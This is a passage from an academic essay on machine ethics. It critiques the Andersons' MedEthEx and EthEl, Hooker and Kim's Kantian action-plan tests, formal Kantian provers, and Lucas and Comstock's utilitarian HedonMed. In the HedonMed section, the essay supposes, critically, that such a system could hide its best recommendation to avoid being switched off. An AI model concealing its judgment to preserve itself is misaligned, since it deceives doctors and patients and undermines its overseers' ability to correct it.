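The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whom Tobia and colleagues list among the critics of moral intuitions, questions the origins of intuitions more than their variability. In a 1974 article, he argued that many of our judgments about particular cases probably derive from discarded religious systems or from customs that once helped a group survive, so a moral theory gains nothing by agreeing with them. He later made a similar argument about the trolley problem, saying that we recoil from pushing a man but feel much less about moving a switch because our ancestors lived in small groups where violence was always face to face.

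If Singer is right, the Andersons are mistaken in their fourth requirement for an ethical theory, that it should match the intuitions of expert ethicists. His objection applies even when every ethicist gives the same verdict however the case is worded. But Tobia and colleagues also cite him as someone who regards philosophers as experts in ethics. The two positions are compatible, because a person can be good at arguing from moral premises without having a special ability to intuit the answer to a case.

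Defenders of intuition reply that every moral theory has to start from some premise that it does not derive from anything more basic. Singer's own view needs the premise that one person's suffering matters as much as another's. Tobia and colleagues also ask how anyone could show that philosophers' intuitions are more accurate than other people's. There is no generally accepted way to find out whether a moral claim is true, and most of the methods philosophers favor rely on intuitions.

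This reply works against anyone who rejects all intuition. It doesn't show that verdicts on cases are a good starting point, since Singer can say that a general premise is less likely to depend on whether someone touches the victim. That is plausible, but the experiments support it only weakly. The order of the cases influenced how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, a general principle, in the 2012 experiment but not in the larger one.

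### Training on cases where ethicists agree

This evidence should be less of a problem for the Andersons, because they choose cases on which they believe ethicists agree, while most of the experiments use dilemmas that divide philosophers. In the larger trolley experiment, ratings of Switch, which people found close to neutral, moved by a full point when the order changed. Ratings of Push, which most people thought clearly wrong, moved by only 0.3 points (*d* = 0.18). Firm judgments seem harder to shift, and the judgment that a doctor should respect a religious patient's refusal of antibiotics is probably firmer than most people's view of Switch. But nobody has run these experiments on MedEthEx's cases, and in the Andersons' own test, ethicists disagreed most about the kind of dilemma it handles.

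The wording can also produce agreement that would not otherwise exist. If a researcher puts the disease problem to five philosophers in terms of deaths, and each has a 79% chance of choosing the risky program, all five will choose it about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). The researcher might then add the case to the training set as a consensus judgment. With the other wording, all five would choose the safe program about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). Two research teams could therefore train their systems on opposite verdicts, each with unanimous support.

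MedEthEx's chemotherapy case could easily be subject to this effect. One can say that the treatment would give the patient a few more months, or that he will die a few months sooner without it.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when ethicists share their mistakes. The first column of the table below uses the earlier example, in which each ethicist gets one verdict in five wrong and all errors are independent. In the second column, a shared bias makes everyone wrong in one case in ten, and in the remaining cases each ethicist errs independently one time in nine. Each ethicist is still wrong in one fifth of all cases, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

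| | Independent errors only | Shared bias in a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Five ethicists, all right | 33% | 50% |
| Five ethicists, all wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| Unanimous verdicts of five that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Unanimous verdicts of twelve that are wrong | 1 in 17 million | Almost 1 in 3 |

If ethicists share a bias, asking more of them makes their unanimous verdicts *less* reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake and breaks a correct consensus, while the biased cases remain unanimous. The example is exaggerated, because a real bias seldom affects everyone. But it shows that we cannot infer how often the ethicists were right from the 88% agreement in the Andersons' test alone.

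The researchers could easily reduce biases of wording and order by giving one wording to six of the twelve ethicists and another to the other six. If only the first wording misleads people, those who read the second will mostly get the case right, and the two groups will disagree. The share of cases in which all twelve are wrong would then fall from one in ten to about two in ten million. The researchers would lose some training cases, but they should want to exclude these because the wording may have misled some of the ethicists.

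Framing may affect the numbers that ethicists assign to the duties as well as their verdicts, so those numbers should also be checked. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that even if the content of our intuitions is fairly stable, we still have to account for how framing changes their strength. In MedEthEx, for example, changes in the numbers could alter the learned principle.

Suppose the ethicist gives the same four verdicts, but a vivid description of the cancer leads him to score the harm to the chemotherapy patient as severe instead of moderate. The differentials for trying again change from (2, 2, −2) to (4, 2, −2). The program now needs a nonmaleficence bound of only −3 in the low-stakes clause, instead of −1, and the other clauses stay the same. For a patient who refuses blood-pressure tablets because of a false rumour, accepting the refusal has the differentials (−2,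 0, 2) and passes the looser clause. Trying again still passes the harm clause, so each action is preferable to the other. The same happens if the patient would also lose some benefit. Scoring one harm a point worse, without changing any verdict, therefore makes two of MedEthEx's 18 answers contradictory.

None of these checks would expose the kind of error Singer has in mind. If the whole profession has inherited a mistaken conviction, ethicists will give the same verdict whatever the wording or order of the cases, and will score the duties to match. Finding such a mistake would require a way to test moral rules without relying on ethicists' verdicts about cases.

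## Deriving rules from consistency instead of intuition

Hooker and Kim propose to test a rule by checking whether the reasons behind it are consistent, without asking ethicists about cases. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, though they do not follow his texts strictly. They begin with a theory of what an action is and derive three tests from it for the rules that people program into machines.

### Reasons and action plans

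Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, adopt a "dual standpoint" theory of action. Physical causes explain everything a human body does, but behaviour counts as action only if the agent's reasons can explain it too. In their example, a hiccup is not an action because nobody hiccups for a reason, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is, since the person can explain that it often helps and is worth a try. The reasons may be poor, but they must be coherent enough to explain what the person did.

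Someone who acts on reasons has decided to act whenever those reasons apply, so the decision has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Hooker and Kim call such a conditional an action plan. Suppose that agent *a* walks into a shop, sees watches in an open case with no guards or cameras, and steals one. The plan is:

$$C_1(a)\wedge C_2(a)\Rightarrow_a A_1(a)$$

Here *C*₁(*a*) means that *a* would like a new watch, *C*₂(*a*) that *a* can get away with stealing one, and *A*₁(*a*) that *a* steals it. The arrow means that *a* regards the two conditions together as sufficient reason for the theft, and each of them as necessary. It does not stand for logical implication or a psychological cause. Programs consist largely of if-then instructions, so action plans suit machines well. In the 2018 article, the moral agent is the programmer, not the machine, and the tests apply to what the programmer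 may put into the machine.

A plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons allow. An ambulance driver might plan to use the siren in heavy traffic, although nobody is ill, because he is late for an appointment with his boss and thinks he can get away with it. If he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children from day care, the boss is not really part of his reasons. His true plan is to use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time, he will otherwise be late, and he can get away with it. Formally, if *C* ⇒ *A* is an agent's action plan, and *C*′ is a stricter set of conditions (*C*′ implies *C*, but *C* does not imply *C*′), then *C*′ ⇒ *A* is not the agent's action plan.

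This requirement stops a designer from passing the tests by splitting one plan into many narrow instructions. In the 2019 article's example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes a separate instruction for every route and hour, each telling the ambulance to use its siren when the patient is in no danger. Each instruction applies so seldom that other drivers would never notice. But the designer has the same reason for all of them, to get patients to their destinations faster, so the tests apply to the general plan.

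### The three tests

The tests use three symbols, given here in the slightly clearer notation of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously* (Thomas Donaldson is a business ethicist):

- *P*(*S*) means that it is physically possible for the statement *S* to be true.
- □ₐ*S* means that rationality requires *a* to believe *S*.
- ◇ₐ*S* means that *a* can rationally believe *S*, or in other words that rationality does not require *a* to deny it.

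The generalisation test starts from the universality of reason, the premise that a justification does not depend on who one is. If wanting a watch and being able to steal it justify the theft for *a*, they justify it for anyone in the same position. Hooker and Kim infer that *a*, in choosing to steal, chooses theft for everyone with those reasons. An action plan passes the test if:

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

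In words, *a* can rationally believe it possible that everyone adopts the plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* still acts on them. The watch thief fails this test because if everyone stole under these conditions, the shop would lock up its watches and install cameras, and the thief could no longer get away with it. The ambulance driver's general plan fails too, because the city would start to monitor its drivers. His narrow plan about the boss would pass, since such appointments are rare.

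The joint autonomy test excludes plans that interfere with other people's. Let *C*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) ⇒ *A*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) be the plans of the other agents *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and let the hooked arrow followed by "not" mean that one action interferes with others. The plan *C*(*a*) ⇒ *A*(*a*) violates the agents' joint autonomy if:

$$\Box_a P\Big(C(a)\wedge\bigwedge_i C_i(a_i)\Big)\ \wedge\ \Box_a\Big(A(a)\hookrightarrow\neg\bigwedge_i A_i(a_i)\Big)$$

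So *a* must believe both that all the conditions could hold at once and that *a*'s action would then interfere with the others' actions. The test covers groups as well as individuals because someone who throws a bomb into a crowd is certain to interfere with somebody's plans, but may not be certain to interfere with any particular person's.

Suppose that *b* wants to catch a bus and plans to cross the street if no cars are coming. The road is clear, *b* steps out, and *a* pulls *b* back. The conditions of both plans hold and the pull prevents the crossing, so *a* has violated *b*'s autonomy. Now suppose that *a* pulls *b* back because of an approaching car that *b* has not noticed. The physical interference is the same, but *a*'s plan has the condition "a car is coming", and *b* decided to cross only if no car is coming. These conditions can never hold together, so the plans do not conflict.

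Hooker and Kim add two qualifications. Informed consent removes the violation, because what the person consents to becomes part of their own plan. For example, someone who agrees to surgery plans to travel next month *if there are no complications*. Stopping unethical behaviour is also not a violation if the intervention stops nothing else. A robot may grab the arm of someone stealing a telephone, but it may not lock someone in a closet to prevent tax evasion, since this would also prevent many ethical actions.

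Finally, the utilitarian test compares the plans that remain:

$$\Diamond_a\,\forall A'\Big(E\big(C(a),A'(a)\big)\rightarrow u\big(C(a),A(a)\big)\ge u\big(C(a),A'(a)\big)\Big)$$

The function *u* gives the total net expected utility of an action under the conditions *C*(*a*). *E* restricts the comparison to available actions that pass the other two tests. The plan passes if *a* can rationally believe that no such alternative would produce more utility. The order of the tests protects individuals. Sending an innocent manager to prison interferes with nearly everything she plans to do, so the company has to rule out false testimony before considering how many shareholders would gain.

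### The patient who refuses her medication

The Andersons' ethicist judged that a system should not notify the overseer when a patient refuses a drug that would only make her a little more comfortable, because notifying goes against her autonomy. Hooker and Kim argue that notifying passes their autonomy test. The patient may want nobody to know, but a wish is not an action plan. She may plan not to tell the overseer herself, but the system's report does not stop her from keeping silent. Hooker and Kim see no sign that either option fails the generalisation test, and they assume that notifying has the higher expected utility because the drug does some good. They focus on autonomy and do not state a verdict, but on these assumptions only notifying passes all three tests, so their reasoning implies the opposite of the Andersons' answer.

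The result depends heavily on the assumption about utility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisor has a 20% chance of persuading the patient to take a drug worth 1 unit of comfort, and that there is an 80% chance the report will annoy her by half a unit. Notifying then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 and not notifying has 0, so the third test supports the Andersons' verdict. Although the autonomy test leaves out the patient's wishes, they still affect the utility function, where somebody has to weigh them against her comfort.

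The two theories differ more on MedEthEx's dilemma, which Hooker and Kim do not discuss. A doctor who tries again to change a patient's mind does not prevent him from refusing again, so a second attempt passes the autonomy test even if his refusal is fully autonomous. If the attempt has some chance of success and does little harm in itself, the utilitarian test then requires it whenever the treatment would do any good. This would change nine of the 18 verdicts from "accept" to "try again", including the one on the man whose religion forbids antibiotics. Many doctors probably would go back to him at least once. But the ethicists thought that respecting a considered decision sometimes means leaving the patient alone, and this is hard to express in a theory that protects only action plans.

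Hooker and Kim then change the case so that a report has consequences. In the 2019 version, the drug keeps a patient from becoming disoriented, and the nursing home confines disoriented patients because the streets outside are busy. Now a report may stop her from going out. Hooker and Kim's answer is that the system may inform the staff only if she agreed to such reports when she entered the home. Their formal argument compares the system's rule with two plans that a patient might have:

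| The patient's plan | Rule: report a refusal if she has consented | Rule: report every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "If I have taken the drug and want to go out, I will" | No conflict, because she cannot both have taken the drug and not taken it | No conflict, for the same reason |
| "If I have not consented, have not taken the drug and want to go out, I will" | No conflict, because she cannot both have consented and not consented | Conflict, because all the conditions can hold together |

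The table leaves out a patient who consented earlier, now refuses the drug and still plans to go out. Hooker and Kim exclude her by holding that a rational plan must take her earlier consent into account. They count consent as valid only if she understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives, but they do not say whether she can withdraw it. If she agreed in March and objects in June, the designer has to decide which counts, because the formula works equally well with either.

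### Finding the true plan

Hooker and Kim conclude that they have "removed any reliance on human moral intuitions". They admit that people still have to identify the action plans, apply the tests and decide what it is rational to believe, but they regard these as factual judgments.

Kant's critics have long objected that one can tailor the description of an action until it passes his test. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so lenders would go on trusting borrowers even if every John Doe lied. Hooker and Kim answer this objection well for the ordinary liar. His name is not in fact one of his reasons, because he would lie under any other name too.

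A harder case is someone whose reasons really are that narrow, such as a man who sincerely believes that being called John Doe entitles him to lie, and who would never lie otherwise. His plan is already as general as his reasoning, so it passes the generalisation test, and only the other two tests can rule it out. Objecting that a name is no reason at all requires a judgment about which features of a situation matter morally. The same difficulty arises in GenEth when an ethicist enters rudeness as a feature.

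A machine's rules may also have no single set of reasons behind them, because engineers with different aims write them and, increasingly, a neural network selects the action. For a neural network, Hooker and Kim suggest the plan "if a network with this architecture and training recommends the siren, use the siren". The designer would then have to find out what would happen if every ambulance obeyed such a network, which Hooker and Kim admit could be difficult because the network is not transparent.

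### Letting data settle the facts

In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed using data to answer the factual questions. They accept that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion, so they reject systems that learn right and wrong by imitating people. They also support their distrust of ethicists with experiments on philosophers' judgments, which are better evidence than the 2018 article's review of ethicists' conduct. Their hybrid method applies each ethical principle to a particular plan to produce a "test proposition", a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. It then uses observation, surveys or machine learning to determine whether the statement is true.

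Suppose an ambulance plans to use its siren whenever this would save time. The proposition to test is that the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. Similarly, a survey of shopkeepers could show how they would respond to widespread theft. Public opinion can also be relevant as a fact. Pushing into traffic from a side street may be acceptable where drivers expect it, but where nobody does, it may cause an accident, and waiting for a gap has the higher utility.

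This division of labour is sensible and shows exactly where opinions may enter. But the most important facts concern a hypothetical world. There is no city where every ambulance abuses its siren, so a learning system would have to extrapolate from other traffic data, and people are often wrong about how they would behave. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, the philosopher Fritz McDonald (2022; not the McDonald who co-wrote the framing studies) doubted that AI systems could imagine such worlds or judge what is rational to believe. Language models now readily answer such questions, which weakens his objection somewhat, but their fluent answers may still be poor predictions.

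One of Kim and colleagues' driving cases shows that rational belief is not simply a matter of fact either. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the driver brakes hard, the second car may crash into the first. They conclude that the driver should brake. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that the second car *might* not hit the first, even if avoiding a collision is improbable. Not braking fails the test because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape serious injury.

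But it is also possible, though improbable, that the pedestrian will jump clear. If a small chance of avoiding harm is enough to permit braking, it should be enough to permit driving on, and a drunk driver could use the same argument to justify driving home. If it is not enough, both options may fail the autonomy test. Kim and colleagues get the result they want only if the permissible level of risk lies between the risk of braking and the risk of driving on, and neither logic nor traffic data can determine where that level is. The number of people at risk also makes no difference. Since only braking passes the autonomy test, they see no need for the utilitarian test, and their answer would be the same if the vehicle behind were a coach with forty passengers.

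### Harmless plans that fail and harmful plans that pass

A person who dislikes crowds might plan to shop at eight in the morning because the shop is quiet then. If everyone who dislikes crowds did the same, the shop would no longer be quiet. One of the shopper's reasons would no longer apply, just as the watch thief's would not, so the plan fails the generalisation test even though nobody thinks early shopping is wrong.

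Hooker and Kim could say that the shopper's true plan is to go whenever the shop is quietest. If everyone did this, customers would spread out over the day and the plan might pass. This plan seems to describe many shoppers, but some choose eight o'clock out of habit, and it would be strange if only they acted unethically. Someone might also look for the better description only because they already know that shopping early is harmless.

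McDonald gives an example of a harmless plan that fails the autonomy test. Two guests at a party each plan to eat the last slice of brie. The first to reach the table takes it and thwarts the other's plan, but has done nothing wrong.

The obvious repair is to add a condition to the second guest's plan: "if there is still a slice left, I will eat it". Taking the slice then makes the condition false instead of blocking the action. But the same repair could excuse almost anything. If *b* plans to cross the street "if nobody holds me back", then holding *b* back is no violation either. To forbid holding *b* back but allow taking the last slice of cheese, one has to say which conditions belong in a person's plan. The natural answer is that people may expect others not to seize them but may not expect others to leave them the last slice, which is a moral distinction. Hooker and Kim do not analyse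 interference further, because they consider the concept clear enough for practical purposes.

McDonald also describes two harmful policies that he believes pass all three tests. In the first, the buyers of a self-driving car sign a contract under which the car keeps them locked in unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. In the second, everyone in a society agrees that a car facing an unavoidable crash may steer into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. Everyone has consented, everyone could adopt the policy, and it maximises utility. McDonald thinks both policies are wrong because they treat people merely as means.

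Hooker and Kim can answer the first case fairly well. They require that giving consent is itself a coherent action plan and that people have realistic alternatives, and it is doubtful that anyone could coherently plan to give up control of every future car journey. The second case is harder. Each person might accept the policy to lower their own risk of dying on the road, which looks like a coherent reason. Hooker and Kim could accept the policy and dismiss McDonald's verdict as an intuition, but their objection to the Andersons, about the manager and the shareholders, also relies on readers agreeing that false testimony is wrong.

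Some of McDonald's other criticisms have less force because the tests support one another. He points out that a world in which nobody helps others is possible, so the generalisation test does not forbid indifference. The utilitarian test forbids it, since helping usually produces more utility, but this test is very demanding. As McDonald remarks, a car that maximised utility might refuse to take its owner to buy brie because the owner could be doing something more useful. Whoever programs the utility function *u* must also decide what utility is and how to combine it across people. Kim and colleagues leave the first question open, mentioning happiness as one candidate. On the second, they note that one might give priority to the person who is worst off, but they choose simple addition as a good enough approximation for many purposes.

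### Why accept the tests?

The three tests might still be free of intuition if they followed from the consistency of reasons alone. The argument for them begins with a premise few people would deny: if reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. But Hooker and Kim go further and say that every choice for oneself is a choice for all agents. A thief could accept the premise and reject this claim. He might grant that others would be just as justified in stealing, while hoping that they don't. Since most people don't steal, his reasons remain true, and he has not contradicted himself.

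The argument for respecting autonomy has a similar gap. Hooker and Kim argue that if *a* interferes with *b* for certain reasons, *b* could have the same reasons to interfere with *a*. Then *a* would endorse interference with *a*'s own plans, and so decide not to do what *a* has decided to do. But a runner trying to win a race can accept that her rivals have equally good reasons to beat her and may try, without deciding that they should succeed. Hooker and Kim need a stronger premise, perhaps that a person who regards a reason as sufficient must be willing to see everyone act on it successfully. This is an attractive ideal of fairness, but consistency alone does not require it.

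In 2019, Hooker and Kim say that they cannot offer a full argument for the dual standpoint theory, and invite readers to accept it and see what follows, since "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". In 2021, Kim and colleagues decline to defend their choice of principles. A reader who judges the theory by its results will probably look at its verdicts, and Hooker and Kim encourage this by pointing out, for example, that the generalisation principle permits the lie told by the office workers who hid Anne Frank's family from the Nazi police. The workers lied to avoid giving the family away, and lying would still achieve this if everyone in their position did it, even if the police believed none of them. This verdict supports the principle only for someone who already thinks the lie was right.

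Intuition therefore seems to help select the tests, though it matters less than in the Andersons' method. In MedEthEx, reversing one verdict on a cancer patient changed four others, whereas an unusual opinion about one patient does not change the generalisation formula. The formulas also come with an argument, so a critic can identify the step that fails. A critic who disagrees with a verdict in the Andersons' method can often offer only a contrary verdict.

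### Kantian logic on a machine

Hooker and Kim apply the tests by hand in all their articles, including the one with Donaldson, and report no running program. In 2018 they suggested an "ethical blocks world", a simplified setting in which every agent has precisely defined plans and ethical assessment becomes pure computation, but they did not build it. Kim and colleagues mostly leave engineering aside. They do say that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules, and that generating the test propositions automatically should be fairly straightforward, though less so for the utilitarian test.

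Singh ran a Kantian test on a computer using Isabelle, software that checks logical proofs and can find many of them automatically. Singh added about 100 lines to an existing library for a logic of obligation in which duties depend on circumstances. A maxim, Kant's term for the principle on which a person acts, consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted the maxim.

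At this stage, the computer showed that Kant's principle did not already follow from the underlying logic and that adding it caused no contradiction. An earlier version of the principle did cause a contradiction because it also covered empty maxims, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude them.

Singh then had Isabelle prove that lying is wrong but joking is permissible. By definition, a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, while a joke does not need to be believed. Singh assumes that if everyone uttered a certain falsehood, nobody would believe it. The program also permits a lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that this lie is permissible because the murderer conceals his intentions, so he expects an honest answer and believes the lie. Singh wrote her assumptions into the program, but according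 to a comment in the published code, the proof uses none of them, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

Korsgaard's argument also differs from Hooker and Kim's argument for Anne Frank's protectors. She accepts that hers does not apply to a murderer who announces his intentions, and thinks one should refuse to answer him. Hooker and Kim's argument would permit lying to him, because it does not depend on whether the liar is believed. The two theories both start from universal reasons, but they give different advice about police who openly hunt for a family.

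Singh evaluated the program with eight tests, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether it can prohibit killing as well as lying. The underlying logic passed none of them. A formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, which Singh also programmed, passed two, and Singh's own passed all eight. The perfect score is not surprising, because Singh used the tests to guide the work. Singh also derived the tests partly from moral intuition. They measure whether the program behaves as a Kantian would expect, so passing them does not show that its advice is good.

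Other researchers have worked on Kant's second formula, which forbids treating people merely as means. Singh describes a system by Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen as one of the first to formalise and implement it. McDonald would prefer this formula, but he warns that a machine would need ethical insight to recognise a person, or to tell when someone is treating a person merely as a means.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) returns to universal laws with a new logic called FULL. It represents a maxim as an act done for a purpose, and a maxim is permissible if an agent can will both it and its universal version without contradiction. Olson reports no program but proves on paper that it is wrong to make a false promise to get travel money, to murder a rival for a job, or never to help anyone in order to have more leisure. The third proof covers the kind of indifference that McDonald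 found missing from the generalisation test. A person must be alive to will anything, and nobody can stay alive without help from others, so nobody can consistently will a world without help.

The proof about promises shows how much depends on the facts that a programmer supplies. Olson assumes that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise to repay brings money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The last assumption is much too strong. If a single false promise destroys all trust, the borrower's own lie already defeats its purpose, so the proof reaches a contradiction without needing the universal law. If the program's description of the world includes one false promise by anybody, the same rules also prohibit an *honest* promise to repay, because no promise could then bring in any money. Olson does not draw these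 conclusions, but they follow from the published rules. Olson does acknowledge that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

In both systems, a person also has to write the maxim. Olson notes that someone could truthfully describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells, and that the system might then classify the maxim as permissible. Choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition, so Olson claims to reduce the need for it, not necessarily to remove it. Singh considers the program unready for deployment for a similar reason. A military drone would have to turn its situation into a maxim, for instance that in wartime it will attack a factory beside a hospital to bring peace sooner. A language model could write such a maxim today, but it could also leave out the hospital, and the theorem prover would then evaluate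 a different plan.

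## Calculating welfare, or taking judgments from other people

Someone has to describe a plan correctly before a Kantian test can begin. Information about welfare might be easier to give to a machine, because patients can at least report how much pain they are in. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) return to utilitarianism, which the Andersons had tried in their program Jeremy and then abandoned. They argue that a machine may eventually need only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare. Other researchers still start from human judgments about cases, but take them from the public, from a series of earlier decisions, or from very large collections of lay opinion.

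### Good enough instead of best

To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough without searching for the best one. A man selling his car satisfices if he takes the first offer above the price he had in mind. Jeremy, by contrast, always recommended the action with the highest total. Lucas and Comstock count a decision as good enough if it makes some people happier overall and nobody less happy. They include the burden of gathering information in the calculation.

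Their argument has two premises: human beings have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and artificial agents have the same duties. They consider whether a machine might also have a duty to defer to human judgment, but reject the idea because human judgment is prone to prejudice. This seems too quick, since a care robot could have good reason to defer to a nurse who is sometimes biased. She is accountable for the patient and may know something the robot does not.

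The strict definition protects individuals better than Jeremy did. Killing one person to save five takes everything from the victim, so it is not good enough, however large the total. But the definition handles one of Lucas and Comstock's own examples badly. Peter will die without a drug that would also relieve Paul of a small, tolerable pain. They say that a doctor who follows their theory will not hesitate to put Peter first. Suppose there is only enough of the drug for one of them. Compared with doing nothing, giving it to either man is good enough, because it helps him and leaves the other as he was. A satisficing machine may act on any option that is good enough, so it could treat Paul's pain and let Peter die. Compared with each other, neither use is good enough, because each deprives one man of the drug.

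Lucas and Comstock also require that no informed and reasonable person could reject the choice. This does favour Peter, but deciding what a reasonable person could reject is itself a moral judgment. In their last sentence, they also give the machine a duty "to produce the greatest good", which is maximising again.

### HedonMed and the sums attributed to EthEl

Lucas and Comstock call their imagined agent HedonMed, and they say it requires technology that was not yet available. It would collect every relevant fact about a patient, find all the courses of action that are good enough, and take one of them. It would value autonomy only as a contribution to welfare, since feeling in control is an important part of a good life. HedonMed would go against a patient's wishes only on the rare occasions when her welfare required it.

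They compare HedonMed with EthEl, the Andersons' medication reminder, which they describe as adding up duty values. In their example, a patient called Edith has not taken her medicine. They give the values for reminding her at each of three times, but they give the values for not reminding her only for the first of these times. The table fills in the missing values for the other two times on the assumption that harm and benefit only change sign.

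| Time | Remind | Sum | Do not remind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Later | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1, 2) | 0 |
| Latest | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | (−2, −2, 2) | −2 |

By addition, EthEl should start to remind Edith at the second time. But the Andersons' learned principles add nothing up, and here the difference matters. The values in the last row are exactly those of MedEthEx's antibiotic case, in which the ethicists told the health worker to accept the refusal. Lucas and Comstock quote MedEthEx's rule, to challenge a decision only if it is not fully autonomous, as EthEl's discovery. By that rule an autonomy value of 2 settles the matter, and Edith should be left in peace at all three times. (EthEl's actual principle ignores degrees of autonomy and would remind her once the harm differential reached 1. So Lucas and Comstock are also wrong to think that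 EthEl never overrides a fully autonomous patient.)

They misdescribe prima facie duties in a similar way. In their account, EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a duty, and returns a decision that respects the duty. No such program could work, because in a real conflict every available action goes against some duty. Ross introduced the term "prima facie duty" for duties that other duties can override.

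### The charge about needed exceptions

The Andersons credit Ross's theory because it "allows for needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock object that this begs the question, because a moral theory should determine whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified. We can't assume that they are and then count it in a theory's favor that it allows them.

The charge is fair if the theory is used to argue against a utilitarian. Someone who thinks a large enough benefit should outweigh any refusal will not be persuaded by a theory that makes an exception for fully autonomous patients. But the Andersons were open about the assumption from the beginning, when they made agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists one of their four requirements for a theory.

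Lucas and Comstock also rely on the same standard. In the abstract of the published chapter, they recommend their theory because it gives the "right" judgments about well-established cases, by which they mean intuitively correct ones. They add that it gives the same verdict as a duty-based ethic in the eldercare case. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because they intend to set HedonMed's initial values so that its results resemble EthEl's.

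### Rules for when time runs out

HedonMed needs a lot of information and often would not have enough. For these cases, Lucas and Comstock borrow from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person with full information and plenty of time should work out which action has the best consequences. In daily life people seldom have either, so they should follow rules that earlier generations found useful. The philosopher Gary Varner calls these "Intuitive Level System" rules and compares them to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who cannot see the runway.

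A hospice patient, for example, is deciding whether to take morphine. Some relatives fear that it will dull his mind and weaken his character, while others reply that it works well and that addiction hardly matters in his last weeks. Until someone has gathered and weighed all the facts, he may follow a rule such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes" and accept the morphine. HedonMed would use such a rule only while it was still calculating, and would replace it with its own answer as soon as it had one.

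This leaves out part of the theory. In the passage that Lucas and Comstock quote, Varner says that people who have absorbed the rules hesitate to break them even when they have concluded through clear critical thinking that they should. That hesitation is useful because a completed calculation can still be wrong. HedonMed lacks this hesitation, so a mistaken estimate of a patient's pain would immediately override a well-tried rule.

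The rules can also conflict. Under "take the medicine the doctor prescribes", Edith should swallow her tablet, but under "let adults make their own decisions", the robot should leave her alone. Hare would settle this at the critical level, but HedonMed falls back on rules when it cannot complete a calculation at that level. It would then need a procedure for ranking the rules, which Ross's theory lacks and the Andersons set out to supply. Lucas and Comstock recommend building machines with such rules until better technology arrives, so a machine built on their advice in 2015 would have needed something like a learned principle.

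### Whether HedonMed could outgrow the experts

Lucas and Comstock admit that HedonMed, like EthEl, would start from experts' intuitions, and ask where else anyone could begin. They claim that it could later stop relying on them as information about people's happiness accumulated. An invented example can test this claim.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the ethicists say that the machine should not notify anyone. To reproduce their verdict, the designers enter 1 unit of happiness for the comfort and −2 for the loss of control, a total of −1. Over the next year, the patients in the home rate their mood every evening, and the designers find that a report lowers a patient's happiness by only half a unit on average. The total becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and HedonMed now notifies the doctor. It departs from the ethicists' verdict because of evidence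 they did not have, which a method that only fits verdicts cannot do.

This works if the ethicists' verdict depended on how much patients mind. But an ethicist may think that a competent adult is entitled to keep her refusal private whether she minds or not, and no mood ratings could show that this is false. Mood ratings would settle the question only if happiness were the only good thing. Lucas and Comstock state that assumption at the start, and HedonMed would never revise it.

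HedonMed could not move far from accepted opinion in any case, because doctors will stop using it if they find its advice unacceptable. Lucas and Comstock therefore include public reactions in the calculation. If a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to "pull its plug", that is a decisive reason for HedonMed not to return it, so experts and the public could still block its results on the basis of their intuitions. But HedonMed could then calculate that one treatment was best for a patient and recommend another to avoid being switched off, and the doctor might not know. This is a serious defect in a machine whose authority is supposed to come from the reasons it gives.

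### Asking the public

Germany's committee on automated driving, formed in 2016, shows why someone might turn from experts to the public. It readily prohibited distinctions by age or gender, but it gave no clear answer on whether a car may reduce the number of people injured. It first prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then said that programming for fewer injuries "may be justifiable". Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose using citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when experts reach such an impasse. Both Andersons are among the authors, as is Beishui Liao, who had worked with them on explanation. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* also presents large online studies as an additional resource for politics.

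Experts first choose the features that matter. The researchers then construct dilemmas that combine these features systematically and collect the public's answers. They take the majority's choice in each dilemma as the verdict and run an ILP program on the verdicts to learn a principle. The principle can control a machine and, translated into plain words, can serve as a draft policy.

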